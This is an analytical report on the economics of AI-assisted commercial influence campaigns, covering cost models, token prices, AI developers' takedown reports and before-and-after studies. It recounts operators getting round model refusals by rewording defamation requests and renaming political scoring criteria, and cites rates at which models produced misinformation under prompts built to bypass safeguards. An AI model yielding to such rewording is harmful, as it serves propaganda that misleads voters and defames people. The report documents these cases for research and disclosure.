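Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and can write 10 posts or review 60 AI drafts in that time, and each draft costs $0.001 to generate. A human-written post then costs 50 cents. An AI draft costs 8.43 cents, of which 8.33 cents pays for a minute of the reviewer's time. If a fraction *p* of drafts is usable, each usable one costs 8.43/*p* cents, so AI breaks even when *p* is about 17%.

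| Usable share of drafts | Cost per usable post | Saving compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.3 cents | None. AI costs 69% more |
| 17% | 50 cents | None |
| 25% | 33.7 cents | 33% |
| 50% | 16.9 cents | 66% |
| 75% | 11.2 cents | 78% |
| 100% | 8.4 cents | 83% |

Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in the share of output that is usable. Raising that share from 25% to 50% saves another 17 cents per post, but raising it from 75% to 100% saves less than three. By then, nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time, which a better or cheaper model reduces only if the reviewer can work faster or stop reviewing.

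### Token prices in late 2026

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2023 OpenAI's most powerful model cost $60 per million tokens, or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the November prices of the company's flagship model, Astra, and its everyday model, Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the price of the smaller GPT-6 Luna. *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the 4 December prices of two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

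| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 drafts | 1,000 comments posted by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $28 | $960 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $7 | $240 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $0.89 / $1.51 | $2.23 | $95 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.35 | $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $0.045 / $0.27 | $0.17 | $5.58 |

The last two columns are illustrative. The cost of a draft is based on 2,000 tokens of instructions and context and 300 tokens of output. An agent, a program in which a model operates software by itself, has to read web pages and take several steps to post one comment, so its cost is based on 100,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output. The worker in the example above would cost $500 for 1,000 posts.

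An operator's choice of model makes little difference to the savings on drafting. Even using Astra, at 2.8 cents per draft, would only reduce the saving from 78% to 70% when 75% of drafts are usable. Cheaper tokens have therefore changed the 2023 results very little. Even if generation were free, the average share of drafts that must be usable to break even in Musser's model would fall only from about 25% to 20%, and the saving when 75% are usable would rise from about 69% to 73%.

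Any company can offer an open-weight model to customers, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it. Doubleword, one such host, charges $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output on V4 Flash, and about half that for work that can wait up to a day. Operators who use their own hardware hide their requests from everyone, but they pay for the machines even when they are idle. A small firm would probably pay more per post this way than it would by using a host. Prices also fluctuate. The input price of V4 Flash on OpenRouter nearly tripled on 3 December and fell back the next day, which would have changed the cost of 1,000 drafts by 17 cents.

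### Refusals and human review

Two other assumptions from 2023 are now more outdated than the prices. One is that the best commercial model would give a propagandist more usable drafts than an open-weight one. A refusal counts as an unusable draft, so refusals lower *p*. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) measured how often eight models produced misinformation in response to prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 5.75% of the prompts and GPT-5 for 17%. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did so for 74.25%, and an open-weight model without its safety training for 80%.

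If those rates applied to influence work, operators would prefer open-weight models even if nobody monitored the commercial ones. The rates probably apply to only part of that work, since a model has no reason to refuse to write a comment praising a mayor. Newer models have also replaced most of the eight. But open-weight models can now write convincing short posts too, so commercial services have little advantage left to offset the risk of a ban.

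The other assumption is that a person reads every draft. Musser thought this likely for most campaigns with the models of 2023, except those meant only to distract people, where quality matters less. Whether it makes sense now depends on what a bad post costs. Suppose an unusable post does damage worth *D* when it goes out. Reviewing a draft costs *w*/*R* and catches a bad one with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile only if

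*D* > (*w*/*R*) / (1 − *p*)

With the illustrative wage and reviewing speed, this threshold is 33 cents when 75% of drafts are usable, $1.67 at 95% and $8.33 at 99%. A basic Instagram or X account costs about a cent to replace, so a firm that uses disposable accounts can save money by not reviewing drafts. Review is still worth paying for when a persona took a year to build, since it is worth far more than $8.33. It is also worth paying for when exposure would ruin the client, because one careless post can reveal a whole network. In 2023, for example, some networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message.

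Better models therefore reduce costs more than cheaper ones do, because they let firms stop paying reviewers. If the firm in the example published every draft unread, a usable post would cost about a tenth of a cent instead of 11 cents.

### The cost of a whole campaign

AI that only writes can't save a firm more than the firm spends on writing. If writing makes up 30% of a campaign's cost, a 78% saving on writing cuts the total by 23%.

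The share of costs that goes to writing is uncertain. Musser cites a 2014 budget of $10 million for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll factory, with half set aside for cash payments, probably wages. Some of its 600 employees did other work, so writing must have taken less than half the budget. In the price lists that Recorded Future collected in 2019, writing made up 13% to 31% of the price of an article on the cheapest websites and much less on well-known ones. A firm that mainly places articles therefore has less to gain from AI than one that mainly posts comments. Musser also notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content.

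A firm could also keep its budget and publish more. In a $100,000 campaign, $30,000 for writing buys 60,000 handwritten posts, or about 267,000 reviewed AI posts if 75% are usable. But the firm would need more accounts to publish them and real people to see them. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) points out that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of campaigns, but it is still unclear whether those campaigns change public opinion.

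Writing probably takes a larger share of the cost when a campaign targets search engines and AI assistants, because they distribute the content and the campaign needs few fake accounts or followers. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm hired by Israel's government invented an American think tank and published over 100 reports in its name in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. If each report took a writer one day, the firm would have needed more than a dozen writers, so it probably used AI.

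Lower costs don't necessarily mean lower prices. Since clients can't easily compare offers, a firm with a good reputation could cut its costs by 23% and keep the savings until a rival offered the same work for less.

### Agents that run accounts and write software

Agents raise the limit because they can do more than write content. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a system of agents that picks target communities, invents personas, writes content, posts it from fake accounts and adjusts the campaign based on the response. Agents can also write the software for managing accounts, which firms such as Team Jorge previously had to develop themselves.

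The table below divides an illustrative campaign budget of $100,000 into six parts. It assumes that AI saves 78% on every task it takes over.

| Part of the budget | No AI | AI drafts posts, a person reviews them | Agents also run accounts and write software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $30,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Running accounts | $25,000 | $25,000 | $6,000 |
| Software | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
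| Buying accounts, phone numbers and engagement | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Adverts, influencers and article placement | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Planning and dealing with the client | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $77,000 | $50,000 |

On these numbers, agents more than double the saving, but the firm still pays half its original costs. Planning and access to an audience cost $30,000 throughout, so their share of the budget rises from 30% to 60%.

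The choice of model matters much more for agents than for drafting. At the prices above, a comment posted by an agent costs 96 cents with Astra, nearly twice as much as a handwritten one, but about half a cent with V4 Flash. The real cost would often be lower, because agents repeatedly resend the same text to the model and companies charge less for repeated input. OpenAI discounts repeated input to GPT-6.1 Sol by 95%. The cost of finishing a task can also fall faster than the price of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 20% less than its predecessor's, but Rojas reports that it scored higher on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost.

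AI agents may also use up more accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarises a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation that covered IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said it had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to AI agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. He said the work was defensive research and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns.

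If one account in ten works, each working account costs the firm ten times the listed price. A working basic account would still cost only about ten cents. But a tenfold increase in the price of everything on the budget's fourth line would raise that line from $5,000 to $50,000 and cancel nearly all the savings from AI.

### Three ways the market could change

Lower costs could reorganise the trade in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

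| Hypothesis | Why AI could cause it | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Small sellers enter the market | A newcomer needs fewer writers and programmers before taking on a client | New firms with a handful of staff sell whole campaigns for less than established firms charge |
| One firm or person takes over all the stages | Agents can do work that firms used to buy from specialists | Operators buy less from freelancers, account sellers and software companies while running as many campaigns as before |
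| Clients produce campaigns in-house | A party or ministry can use the same tools as a firm | Investigators trace more operations to clients' own staff, and tenders ask for AI software in place of commenters or campaigns |

Generative AI makes it easier for new sellers to enter the market only if production costs were keeping them out. Politicians in the Philippines hired strategists for their track record, which AI can't supply. New sellers are therefore more likely to appear in bulk commenting, where a client can count the comments, than in planning election campaigns. Falling prices would be better evidence of new entry than a growing list of exposed firms, since the list may grow just because investigators are searching harder.

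The *New York Times* investigation offers some support for the idea that one firm can take over all the stages. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's story, American officials said that agents built on Chinese open-weight models had handled every stage of several campaigns, including opening the accounts. The officials traced two of the campaigns to private companies and called the agents' work crude. However, the officials' description conflicts with Sellek's on how IntelEye got its accounts, the stage that matters most here. The officials' description implies that IntelEye's agents opened the accounts themselves, in which case the company would not have needed an account seller. Sellek says it bought 10,000 accounts, which would make it a large customer of one.

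Musser's argument about incentives weighs against in-house production, at least by governments. Musser expects private firms to adopt AI sooner because they keep what they save, whereas a department whose budget depends on the size of its staff may lose funding by becoming more efficient. Clients who hire a firm so that they can deny involvement would also lose that protection if they ran the campaigns themselves. Some cases may be hard to classify as in-house or outsourced. Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the US military was interested in acquiring technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. If it bought the software and ran the campaigns itself, the work would move in-house, but the software's seller would still have a customer.

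## AI developers' reports on commercial operators

Cost models can estimate what a firm might save with AI, but they can't identify which firms use it or what they use it for. AI developers can see some of this use because operators type their plans and instructions into the developers' models. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the covert operators it bans, and Anthropic followed in 2025.

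### What an AI developer can see

A social media platform usually discovers an operation after its posts have begun to circulate. Anthropic can sometimes find one earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and writing, but its own data doesn't show what happens after the operator posts the material elsewhere. Its investigators rely on public posts, other companies' data and the work of journalists and researchers to find that out.

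Operators have also used chatbots to write sales pitches, staff contracts and progress reports, so developers see some of the same kinds of documents that turn up in leaks. These need the same caution as leaked documents. It is much harder for developers to see who is paying for a campaign, or how much, because a firm can write the whole campaign with a chatbot without mentioning either.

Developers also miss work done on other companies' models. One operator in Bangladesh had Claude write about 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not produce images, so another company's model probably made them. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.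 Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes a Russian network that runs its own models, based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, so no AI company sees its prompts.

The reports therefore cover only operators who chose a monitored service and were caught. They are much better evidence of how firms use AI than of how many firms use it.

### The first commercial cases

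In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta both reported on STOIC, a political campaign firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI found that the firm had generated articles and comments about the war in Gaza, which fake accounts then posted on several platforms. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and reported that the network had apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Soon afterwards, the *New York Times* reported that Israel's diaspora ministry had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it, which the ministry denied.

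In April 2025, Anthropic exposed a network in which an unidentified operator ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). The operator used Claude to write the personas' comments and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The network ran at least four campaigns, on European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan politics. Because the campaigns had little in common, Anthropic thought the network was a commercial service.

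Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked a Philippine campaign to Comm&Sense, a marketing company. The operators used ChatGPT to analyse posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, suggest themes for replies, and write thousands of comments, each up to ten words long. Most praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran, and other accounts posted them under news stories on Facebook. The company also used ChatGPT to write ordinary marketing copy and pitches for the campaign.

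Comm&Sense resembles the Philippine trade that Ong and Cabañes described in 2018, in which advertising professionals sold political work alongside their commercial jobs. At the time, though, the people who ran the fake accounts had to write the comments themselves.

### A French agency and its 70 news sites

The largest publishing operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report consisted of about 70 invented news sites, each paired with an account on X. At least 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the articles. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

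The sites published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages. Some were original, but many were rewrites of real journalists' work. Claude received each request in the same rigid format, with a fixed length and three or four links to other pages on the site, so software could publish the results directly. The operators sometimes had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, and signed the articles with the names of invented journalists.

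AI saves the most money on this kind of work. In 2019, the seller Doctor Zhivago quoted $15 for a short article. At that price, all the articles would have cost about $134,000. Generating them with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $220, assuming 5,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output per article. LKM used a different model, but the price would still have been tiny compared with the cost of hiring writers who could work in 20 languages.

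Anthropic concludes that the network's politics depended on who was paying. It inferred this from the content, which took different sides in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), but it could not identify any customer. The best clue to a customer's identity is a set of 318 articles on the DRC, which mostly supported its government in the conflict with Rwanda and on mineral deals. Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed them.

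Those 318 articles make up less than 4% of the total, and it is unclear what the others were for. They may have been work for other clients or filler to make the sites look like real newsrooms. Anthropic also found that the operators had designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings. That would suit a business that earns its money from advertising and has no political clients, like the second kind of disinformation business that Thomas and Reyes describe. But such a business would have little reason to run 250 commenting accounts, or to publish nearly identical articles about Rwanda and the DRC on several sites within three minutes, as the network did on 11 September 2025. The DRC articles were therefore probably a paid campaign.

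### A platform for Malaysian elections

The second commercial firm in the report is BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Anthropic found "clear links" between BBS and a software platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and says BBS sold access to it. The platform was presented as a tool against disinformation, but the operator's own documents advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

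The operator used Claude to write much of the software. One part combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to choose messages about race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. Another managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. A third ran Malaysia Pulse, an invented news site that rewrote local reporting and republished Russian and Chinese state media without attribution. The operator also produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

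A thousand accounts across 222 constituencies is fewer than five per constituency, so the operation's targeting was far more ambitious than its ability to reach voters. The platform also let users set how many artificial views a post should receive, and someone requested a million in support of the prime minister. The request is not evidence that the prime minister or his party knew about it. At the average price per unit that NATO StratCom COE's researchers paid in 2025, a million units of engagement would cost about €2,500, so building software to produce them makes sense only for a firm that expects many such orders.

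The company disputes Anthropic's account, saying it was not involved in the operation, did not know about it and did not approve it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that political parties called for an investigation and that the communications regulator was reviewing the matter. The government asked Anthropic for information in November, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

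CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation* (2026) reports that the operator unsuccessfully sought a contract with the same regulator. Anthropic itself says only that it found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

### A Kenyan marketer's template

Some sellers use AI for much simpler work. A Kenyan marketer asked Claude for political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic found that the marketer had used the same template, word for word, for shops' posts, with a link in every fifth post.

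The marketer chose the topic, arguments and hashtags before using Claude, so the model only added to the number and variety of drafts. At the illustrative wage and speeds used earlier, a batch would cost $25 by hand and about $6 with AI if three quarters of the drafts were usable. The $19 saving would matter to someone who sells many batches, but not to a politician choosing whom to hire.

Anthropic found the marketer after OpenAI tipped it off about a banned operator who had returned to OpenAI's service. The Kenyan case fits Musser's assumption that a ban is a small expense. So does the case of Comm&Sense, which apparently tried several times to get back into ChatGPT.

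### A private contractor for Chinese provinces

China's provincial governments also buy this work from companies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of an unnamed private technology company with provincial government clients.

The team wrote short comments and made images blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted them alongside links to real news stories. The team also posed as Chinese students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States in messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about American policy failures. When the team asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, the model refused to write personal attacks.

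ChatGPT also wrote code for logging in to several platforms and managing accounts, and it edited the team's work reports. One report about Facebook proposed, as any marketing agency might, combining ordinary posts with paid adverts and testing which topics did best.

OpenAI could not explain why a Chinese contractor preferred an American model. The model's skill in English may be part of the reason, since Ohlberg found that Chinese firms, including GoLaxy, had trouble with foreign-language work. The choice exposed the contractor to an investigation it could have avoided by using a Chinese open-weight model.

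### New sellers, integrated firms or clients doing it themselves

AI could help small sellers enter the market, let one firm take over more stages, or let clients produce campaigns without a firm. The seven commercial cases fit these possibilities to different degrees:

| Operator | Small seller entering | One firm taking over stages | Client working in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC | Doubtful. It was already a campaign firm | Partly. It apparently bought its engagement | No. A ministry reportedly hired it |
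| Network exposed in April 2025 | Unknown, because nobody has named the operator | Yes, for writing and running accounts | No. It seems to have had several clients |
| Comm&Sense | Doubtful. It was a marketing company | Largely. It ran the channels, comments and pitches | No |
| LKM | Doubtful. It was an advertising agency | Largely. It ran the sites, articles and comments | No, although its clients are unknown |
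| BBS (disputed) | Possibly, as a software company | Yes. Its platform covered most stages | Possibly, if customers ran the platform themselves |
| Kenyan marketer | Possibly, but only as a seller of posts | No. AI only replaced the writing | No |
| Chinese contractor | No sign of it | Largely. It handled personas, content and software | No. Provincial governments were the clients |

The reports offer only weak evidence that AI has brought new sellers into the market. Three of the sellers were marketing, advertising or campaign businesses that could already find clients and write for them. AI may have persuaded some of them to take on covert work, but neither developer says when they started. Madung and Obilo's interviews show that individuals were selling political posts in Kenya before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic mentions an operator who was preparing a course on the method, which could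 bring in newcomers if anyone paid for it. The reports contain no prices, so they cannot show whether newcomers are charging less.

There is more support for integration, in which operators do work themselves instead of buying it from others. LKM needed no freelance writers or translators for 20 languages, and BBS's operator could build targeting software, a network of accounts and a news site with the same model. But an AI developer's data, like a platform's, makes operators look more integrated than they are, because the developer sees everything an operator asks the model to do under one account and nothing the operator buys elsewhere. Anthropic does not say where BBS's thousand accounts came from or who verified LKM's accounts. In the one case where a platform published its own findings, STOIC turned out to be a customer of an engagement seller.

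AI could also make outsourcing easier. Coase expected long campaigns to stay under one management because a client or manager has to keep giving directions. In one network that Anthropic found, several people shared an AI agent whose stored files listed approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. People who followed those files could produce consistent material without knowing each other. The network belonged to a political movement, but a firm could use the same arrangement to spread work among cheap contractors.

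### Campaigns that states and parties ran themselves

Six of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report had no known commercial seller, so they show what in-house production with AI looks like.

Three Iranian state institutions used Claude to write manuals, campaign plans and databases of targets. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write stories for a radio station and manage the station's staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. Four other people used Claude to edit copy for Russian state media. One person working for officials of the United Arab Emirates used it to help run about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front charity, and to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

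The other two operations were political. The shared agent belonged to people linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition movement. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that produced fake news in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Each run generated 15 headlines and three full stories. The operator used 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved.

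These cases show that a few people with AI can do planning and writing that used to take an office full of staff. Iran and Russia had their own propaganda staff long before language models, so the cases do not show that clients have stopped hiring firms. The UAE operation comes closest to showing this, since a public relations or lobbying firm might have sold the same fake charity and testimony, but Anthropic does not say whether the officials had used such a firm before.

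Some of these operators still paid for distribution, an expense that AI does not remove in the cost model either. The person behind the UAE operation funded the accounts that spread its material, and one of the Iranian institutions ran paid campaigns on more than 100 channels.

In-house work can also stay labour-intensive when AI is used. The Chinese law enforcement operation that OpenAI described in February 2026 involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its tools included locally run AI models. Chinese provinces were paying a private company, so AI has evidently not led every Chinese client to make the same choice between in-house work and contractors.

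### How far the operations spread

Both developers rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six.

| Category | Commercial operators | States and political groups |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan marketer | None |
| Two | Comm&Sense, LKM, BBS | MEK-linked network |
| Three | None | Iranian institutions, UAE operation, Bangladeshi operator |
| Four | None | Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic |

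OpenAI rated STOIC no higher than category two. It gave the Chinese contractor no rating but found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the contractor's own accounts. In the same report, OpenAI gave a category one rating to a separate Chinese campaign that criticised American tariffs and was connected to accounts attacking OpenAI.

The ratings in the two columns differ less than they appear to. OpenAI reserves category three for operations that get engagement on several platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operator in category three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it found no sign that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI's standard would put the operator in category two. The UAE rating is also based on activity across several platforms.

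The radio operation is a clearer exception. Its material aired daily on 98.9 FM and other local outlets carried it, so it had listeners whether or not AI wrote the scripts. OpenAI found a similar pattern on social media. In one operator's batch of AI-written posts, some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently because some of the posting accounts were far more popular.

Other Russian operators reached readers through real publications. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026) reports that a large South African media group published ChatGPT-written articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", an analyst who did not exist. Other African outlets and MSN also carried them. Publication in the mainstream media is enough to place an operation in category four of the scale. Brandt's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a supposed institute in Israel that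 was apparently at the centre of a Russian operation OpenAI exposed. The institute listed at least three experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of them had heard of it.

None of the commercial sellers seems to have had this kind of access. A firm could buy it, as Recorded Future did in 2019 when it paid for articles in real newspapers, but an AI model cannot supply it.

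### Did the campaigns fail, or were they caught early?

Low engagement could mean that the product does not work or that investigators stopped it before it had time to work. Anthropic favours the second explanation for LKM, which it says it disrupted early.

The dates make this doubtful. LKM registered its sites in mid-2025 and created most of the commenting accounts in June and July. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers. It published nearly 9,000 articles. In October 2026 Jean Sovon reported for Global Voices that journalists in the DRC had never heard of the operation, according to Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA* (2026). If local journalists did not notice a campaign about their own country's war, it probably had little effect there.

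The low engagement with the Philippine comments is also hard to explain by early detection. People see a comment under a news story within hours or days, or not at all. OpenAI found thousands of comments from the operation, and none had more than nine replies, likes or shares. Under one ABS-CBN News post, the operators added several hundred comments to a thread of about 23,000. Later detection would have let them post more comments, but it would not have brought readers to the old ones. The five TikTok channels did better, with 6,000 to 12,000 followers each and over a million views for some videos, though fake accounts may have produced much of that.

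For BBS, early detection is a reasonable explanation. The domain for Malaysia Pulse dates from May 2026, four months before Anthropic's report, and the general election was still to come. Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T, a surveillance vendor, at an even earlier stage, while the company's system was still a pilot. It found no sign that anyone had used the system's 255 or more fake profiles.

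Engagement may also be the wrong measure. LKM wrote its articles partly for search engines, which can show a page to readers who never like or share it. Comments under a TikTok video may be effective if they make the channel look popular. The Breakout Scale doesn't account for either effect, and nobody has measured them for these campaigns.

A campaign that fails to influence the public can still satisfy the client. BBS's platform generated artificial views and displayed the resulting counts, including one in the millions for a senior official's account. To a client, that count would look like success even if no voters had seen the content. Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to write statistical analyses of its campaign, probably for its client. AI thus also makes it cheaper for sellers to produce the evidence clients use to judge the work.

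Finally, the sample may be missing more successful operators. Recorded Future (2025) found that content promoted by CopyCop's sites and allied influencers regularly gets high engagement from real people, and AI developers cannot see how CopyCop uses its models. CopyCop is a Russian state-aligned network that gets much of its reach from those influencers, so its success is weak evidence of what a commercial firm could achieve. But a commercial firm that used open-weight models and found an audience would also be absent from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, unless somebody else caught it.

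### What the developers stand to gain

AI developers have reasons to present misuse in particular ways. Reporting that an operation reached few people suggests that their products do little harm, and reporting that they caught it early suggests that their safeguards work. Saying that a model did the work of a whole office warns of misuse but also makes the model look capable to customers.

Anthropic does report some facts that make it look worse. Claude refused several of the Malaysian operator's requests, including after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator reworded the requests and kept building. In the Central African Republic, Claude objected to scoring staff on their politics, and the operator continued after giving the criteria neutral names. These admissions are more credible than the claim that investigators caught LKM early, because Anthropic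 had nothing to gain from making them.

OpenAI has a stronger conflict of interest in its June 2026 report. The Chinese contractor was criticising data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other campaign was connected to accounts that spread false stories about OpenAI. OpenAI calls the American debate over data centres legitimate and acknowledges that the operation does not appear to have changed public opinion. It also describes AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Although almost nobody saw the operation's comments, the report could easily lead readers to associate opposition to data centres with Beijing.

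Outsiders can check only part of what the developers publish. Anthropic lists some of the websites and accounts it found, so other investigators can examine what those sites and accounts posted. But investigators cannot see the prompts and account records that connect a website to a company, and in the Malaysian case the company denies that connection.

Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, had the same problem with the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report. Their commentary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), notes that every case it discusses came from Anthropic's own account. They urged AI companies to disclose more, notify the people affected and preserve the evidence. Preserving evidence would also help in Malaysia, where a government, a regulator and the accused company all have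 reason to ask what the prompts contained.

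## Before-and-after comparisons since 2022

An AI developer's report can show that a firm used a language model to write thousands of comments, but not how many the firm would have written without one. Before-and-after comparisons address this by measuring the same thing, such as a site's output or the price of a comment, before and after AI arrived. Researchers studying a whole market can use ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing date, but for a single operation they have to work out when it began using AI.

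Something other than AI may have changed over the same period, so the better studies add a comparison group that AI should have affected less. If postings for writing jobs fall by 35% while postings for manual jobs fall by 5%, the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 30 percentage points. Studies of legal freelance work use this method, called difference-in-differences. The studies of influence operations and fake engagement described here have no comparison group, so their results are harder to interpret.

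### One Russian-linked site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and used invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. By then the researchers had collected a nearly complete record of its posts, including 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day.

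They dated DC Weekly's adoption of AI to 20 September 2023. Until then, the site had copied its stories word for word from a few other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. One story from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

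Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch to AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the drop as their baseline. Including the slow months would have made AI look more effective.

Cheaper writing probably explains little of this increase, because the site had been copying its articles and so had spent hardly anything on writing. The operators may have automated other work at the same time. Model notes left in published articles by accident show that the model also scored possible source stories for importance, which could have saved someone from reading them. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other internal changes may have coincided with the switch, and that they don't know what the site cost to run.

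AI more clearly affected which sources the operators used. A site that copies its articles needs sources that already share its politics. After the switch to AI, the operators could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and have the model rewrite it in a tone critical of NATO or the Democrats. Coverage of guns and crime increased, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

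Wack and colleagues also measured the range of topics using entropy. A statistical model estimated what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the article's score was

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. A site that published 28 single-topic articles, each on a different subject, would still average 0, so the wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site broadened its coverage.

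The researchers then tested whether the rewritten articles were less persuasive. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Partisan writers at other outlets had written the older articles, so the test compares AI with stolen professional writing, not with the work of a troll factory's low-paid staff.

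DC Weekly mainly served to launder a dozen or so invented stories, such as one that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated. Most of the extra articles were other material, probably there to make the site look real. AI increased the amount of this background material, but the study doesn't show that it helped any false story spread further.

Commercial firms might also use AI differently depending on how they are paid. A firm paid by the post has a reason to publish more, while one paid a fixed fee could keep its output the same and employ fewer people. A study that measured only output would not detect the reduction in staff.

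Extending this method to many sites would be difficult because few operators leave such an obvious date. An AI-text detector could supply one, but *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) shows that dating adoption by the first flagged text can create an apparent increase in output where none exists. Suppose a firm randomly publishes either one or three articles each month, and a detector flags 20% of articles regardless of whether AI wrote them. Months with fewer articles are less likely to contain a flagged one, so the months before the first flag average 1.78 articles, while the months after it average two. Output appears to have risen by 12% although nothing changed. The DC Weekly comparison largely avoids this problem because the site published dozens of articles a day and changed its whole method at once.

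### What fake engagement cost from 2019 to 2025

NATO StratCom COE has bought fake engagement in six rounds, four before ChatGPT's release and two after it. *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay and Fredheim, 2022) lists the first three rounds side by side. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the last two.

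| Year | Spent | Comments | Likes | Views | Other | Units per euro | Most a comment can have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 3,530 | 25,750 | 20,000 | 5,100 followers | 181 | 8.5 cents |
| 2020 | €300 | 1,150 | 9,690 | 323,202 | 3,726 shares | 1,126 | 26.1 cents |
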